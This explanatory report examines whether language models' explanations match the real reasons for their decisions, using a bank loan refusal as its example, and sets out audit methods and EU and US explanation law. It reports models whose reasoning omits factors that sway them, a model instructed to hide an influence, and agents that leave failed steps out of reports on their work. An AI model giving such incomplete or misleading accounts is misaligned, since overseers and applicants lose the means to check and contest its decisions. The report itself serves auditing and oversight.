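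Objections to an answer are useful only if they are specific to it. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the model had solved an integral correctly. The objections to its answer were mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but none of them appeared in the solution. Such objections apply to almost any calculation, so they are no reason to reject this one. In the loan example, "the model may have misread her income" is equally uninformative unless it comes with the correct figure. The radiologists' results suggest that a list of alternatives is not a substitute for objections either.

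The officer can also ask for sources. In Kim and colleagues' large experiment, adding sources to answers that had no explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Those sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's sources may not be. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations increased people's trust even when the citations were random, and that trust was lower when people checked them.

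Experts can switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI system's answer, even when they read its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether the passages supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

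| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted the AI's right answer after an initial mistake | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The last column covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The pattern is still a reason for caution, because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without answering the question, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice the difference. A user should therefore look for the sentence in the source that answers the question.

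Sources help most when people open them, but many don't. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong, even participants who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with.

It may work better to check, outside the conversation, one claim that the answer depends on. In the smaller study, a participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first accepted its answer, then found the mistake by checking sources. Participants overcame a wrong first answer in 11 cases, and they had checked sources in seven of them. None of these experiments randomly assigned people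 to check a claim independently, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

In the loan example, the officer can check the debt ratio against the applicant's records and look up the bank's limit. If the explanation gives a limit of 40% but the bank's rules allow 45%, the officer has a good reason to reconsider the refusal. If the bank's limit is 40%, the refusal follows the bank's rules, but the model may still have refused the loan for another reason.

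## What auditors can and cannot take from an explanation

A loan officer wants to know whether to accept a model's refusal of a particular applicant. An auditor may want to know why the model refused that applicant, whether it uses a factor the bank must not use, such as religion, or whether its account of its own actions is true. Explanations, traces and attributions each help with some of these questions.

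| | Prompted explanation | Reasoning trace | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse her? | Suggests reasons to test | May contain steps missing from the explanation, such as a 40% cut-off the bank never set | Estimates how much each measured feature moved the answer |
| Does the model use a forbidden factor? | A mention is a lead, but silence proves little | Same, though a passing remark shows that the model noticed the factor | Can expose the factor, if the analyst measured it over many applications |
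| Is its account of its actions true? | This is often the account in question | May contradict the account | Almost no help, because it doesn't record actions |

An attribution can reveal an influence that is missing from the model's explanation, but the analyst has to choose the features. If the analyst treats the application's free-text box as one feature, the result might show that the box counted against the applicant without showing that the choir was the reason.

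### Auditing one refusal

The auditor first records the exact prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning allowed. The record should also state whether the model gave its decision or its reasons first, and whether the text on file is an explanation, a trace or another model's summary. The prompt must stay unchanged, because adding a request for reasons can change the decision.

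Next, the auditor repeats the original run, say 100 times, and then does the same with altered copies. One copy changes a factor that the explanation mentioned, by lowering debt repayments from 43% of income to 35%. Another changes a factor that it didn't mention, by turning "church choir" into "community choir", which keeps the hobby but removes the religious cue. A third rewords an unrelated sentence, to show how much the answers move when nothing relevant changes. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

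| Version | Refusals in 100 runs | Refusals blamed on debt | Refusals blamed on the choir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 68 | 0 |
| Unrelated sentence reworded | 68 | 66 | 0 |
| Debt repayments at 35% | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| "Community choir" | 51 | 50 | 0 |

Running each version only once would have been almost useless. At a refusal rate of 70%, two runs of the same application give different decisions 42% of the time. With 100 runs per version, chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than

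1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.127,

or about 13 percentage points. The drop of 48 points for debt and the drop of 19 for the choir are both larger than that, and the rewording made almost no difference.

The explanation was therefore right about debt but left out the choir. The third row also casts doubt on how closely the explanations follow the decisions. After the debt ratio fell to 35%, the model still cited debt in 15 of the 22 remaining refusals, so it may cite debt in most refusals, whatever caused them.

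An auditor who tests many factors that the explanation doesn't mention will probably get a false positive. If 20 factors have no effect and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. An auditor looking for a forbidden factor therefore needs a stricter statistical threshold. The auditor also needs many applications, because one applicant can't show how the model treats applicants in general.

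### Factors that models use without mentioning them

Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan experiment with religion appeared earlier, automated this kind of search. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models wrote out their reasoning and gave a yes-or-no decision. For each task, the search went as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications, without the tested model's answers, and suggests factors that might affect decisions.
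2. The tested model decides on the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the researchers drop that factor, because the model already discloses it.
3. A language model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or weakens it. Another model checks that the two versions don't differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidate factors.
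4. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with about 200 applications. The researchers double the number at each stage and stop early when a result is clear or has become very unlikely.
5. They report a factor if it shifts decisions significantly and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

The statistical test, McNemar's test, uses only the flipped decisions. Suppose the bank's auditor tests the choir on 2,500 applications and 200 decisions flip. In b = 130 cases the model refuses only the version with the church choir, and in c = 70 it refuses only the version without it. If the choir had no effect, the flips should split about evenly. The test statistic is

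(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 200 = 18,

and a value that large would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tests. It would pass even after a correction for testing 100 factors, which lowers the usual threshold from 5% to 0.05%. The effect itself is only 60/2,500, or 2.4 percentage points.

The next table lists the factors that made acceptance more likely but that the models usually did not cite. The last column covers all the significant results where the researchers tested a factor in several ways.

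| Task | Favoured factor | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or affiliation associated with Black candidates | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
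| Loans | Racial or ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial or ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. An auditor who tested only for discrimination against these groups would have missed all of these effects. A conventional audit could easily have missed the effects of English and tone on loans too, because neither is on the usual list of protected characteristics. But a lender might have a legitimate reason to consider some factors that the explanations don't mention, so an auditor has to decide whether each one is improper.

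Some individual figures are uncertain, since about a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, although all passed the paired test. The pattern across models and tasks is more convincing than any single result. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times with one model, they found the gender effect every time and the English effect four times, and the runs never contradicted one another. The altered applications may still have carried other cues. For example, a woman's name might suggest something different in a stereotypically male occupation.

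The researchers tested whether the method finds real influences by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain factors. In 40 of the 80 tests, they also told it not to mention the factor in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden influences and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. It missed the other six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor.

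A model may still be influenced by such factors when the search reports none. The search reported none for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, mainly because the model mentioned demographic factors so often that the search dropped 87% of the candidate factors. In one comparison, it mentioned a race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, against 6% for GPT-4.1. On loans, it often wrote that such details were "irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the search could count that as a mention. So a model that falsely denied using religion might pass. An auditor should test denied factors as well as unmentioned ones.

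Training a model to reason at length did not make it noticeably more open about what influenced it. On the loan task, 97.0% of factors were set aside for the reasoning model QwQ-32B because it mentioned them, compared with 97.2% for a related model without that training. Both models had the same number of unmentioned influences.

The search is also limited to factors that someone or something suggests, so a bank's auditor should add the factors that the law forbids and local proxies for them, such as the names of religious schools.

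### Reports on completed work

Many AI systems now act as agents, carrying out a series of steps with software tools. The bank's model might fetch a credit file, calculate the debt ratio, draft the refusal letter and report what it did. The statement "I checked her payment history" is about an event outside the model, so an auditor can compare it with the software's log of the files the model opened. Checking that statement is much easier than finding out why the model refused her.

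Omissions are also a problem when a model reports on its own work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. In the loan example, the credit file might have been missing, and the model might have used the applicant's own figures instead. A report that mentioned only the finished assessment could then mislead the bank even if every sentence in it were true. The bank can instruct the model to list every failed step, but it should also keep the log, because without it the bank can't tell whether a shorter list means that fewer steps failed or that the model left some out.

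### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 also forbids basing such decisions on sensitive data, such as religious beliefs, unless narrow exceptions apply.

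The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the right to information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The company behind the assessment told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false.

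The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty. The judges suggested that, for profiling like this, telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

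The judgment concerned a credit score and did not discuss language models, so its application to prompted explanations is a matter of interpretation. A model's sentence about debt is concise and easy to understand, but the model can write it even if the debt ratio did not influence the refusal. The bank would then be describing a procedure that it had not applied. Nguyen and colleagues found that models' explanations generally lack the information needed to account for their answers, which is another reason to doubt that such text is enough by itself.

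A bank could argue that the law requires an explanation to be intelligible but not complete. If tests confirm that the debt ratio was the main reason, a court might accept an explanation that leaves out minor influences. That argument would be much weaker if one of the omitted influences was religion. The bank would be in a stronger position if it ran the application with a lower debt ratio enough times to know how the decision changes, then told the applicant the result. A model can write such a statement without any test, but earlier experiments showed that these untested statements are often wrong.

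The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank whose officers genuinely review each refusal might argue that it does not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. It gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

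It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply to the bank. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as 2 August 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, kept that as the general starting date but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. In the legislative text from the Council of the EU (2026), the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III and does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

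Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk under this list until December 2027. The bank might also cite a transitional rule in the same text, which says that the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed requirements begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. On that reading, an unchanged loan model from 2026 could stay outside Article 86 even after 2027. Both arguments are interpretations that a court may have to settle.

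The standard for an explanation under Article 86 is also open to interpretation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, argues that the standard from the Austrian case also applies to Article 86, because both laws concern a right to a meaningful explanation that people can use to defend their other rights. BEUC wants explanations to be informative enough for people to recognise a breach and complain to a regulator. Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision. A bank could argue that when an officer decides, the main elements are the officer's reasons, but it would still have to explain the system's role.

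The Digital Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office the power to order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems, and to fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. A company that copied its model's explanation into a reply without testing it could be fined if the explanation turned out to be wrong. The Office mainly supervises systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include some systems from financial institutions.

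In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough for a lender to say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

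This comes close to a legal requirement for faithful explanations, though it covers only the principal reasons. A letter that cites the debt ratio may be adequate if that was the main reason for the refusal, but if the main reason was the choir, the letter would be false, however reasonable it sounded. A letter that named the choir would meet the duty to state reasons but reveal a different violation, because the Act also forbids religious discrimination. How these rules apply to text from a language model is again a matter of interpretation, but they put the duty on the lender, which can't meet it by showing only that its model wrote the reasons.

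### Judging an explanation by the action it supports

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that current tests can measure the faithfulness of language models' explanations. They propose also judging explanations by their "actionability", meaning whether they help someone make a better-informed decision and act on it. They suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, instead of as reports on the model's reasoning. In medicine, for instance, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. When systems decide on their own, they think developers, regulators and affected people can use explanations to investigate and contest the decisions.

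Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. They also consider models' explanations insufficient on their own for fully automated, high-stakes decisions. Their paper is an opinion piece without experiments, but they suggest measuring whether explanations improve people's accuracy, reduce harmful overrides or help people recognise when to seek human review.

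The two positions are hard to combine as general rules, because an argument can be useful even if it played no part in the model's answer. A loan officer who checks the stated debt ratio and the bank's limit is acting on facts about the applicant and the bank, so it doesn't matter whether those facts affected the model's answer.

By contrast, if the applicant spends her savings on reducing her debts to 35% of her income and applies again, she is relying on the explanation as a description of how the model decides. If the choir was the real reason for the refusal, she may be refused again. An auditor who clears the model of religious bias because its explanations mention only debt makes the same mistake, and it affects every later applicant.
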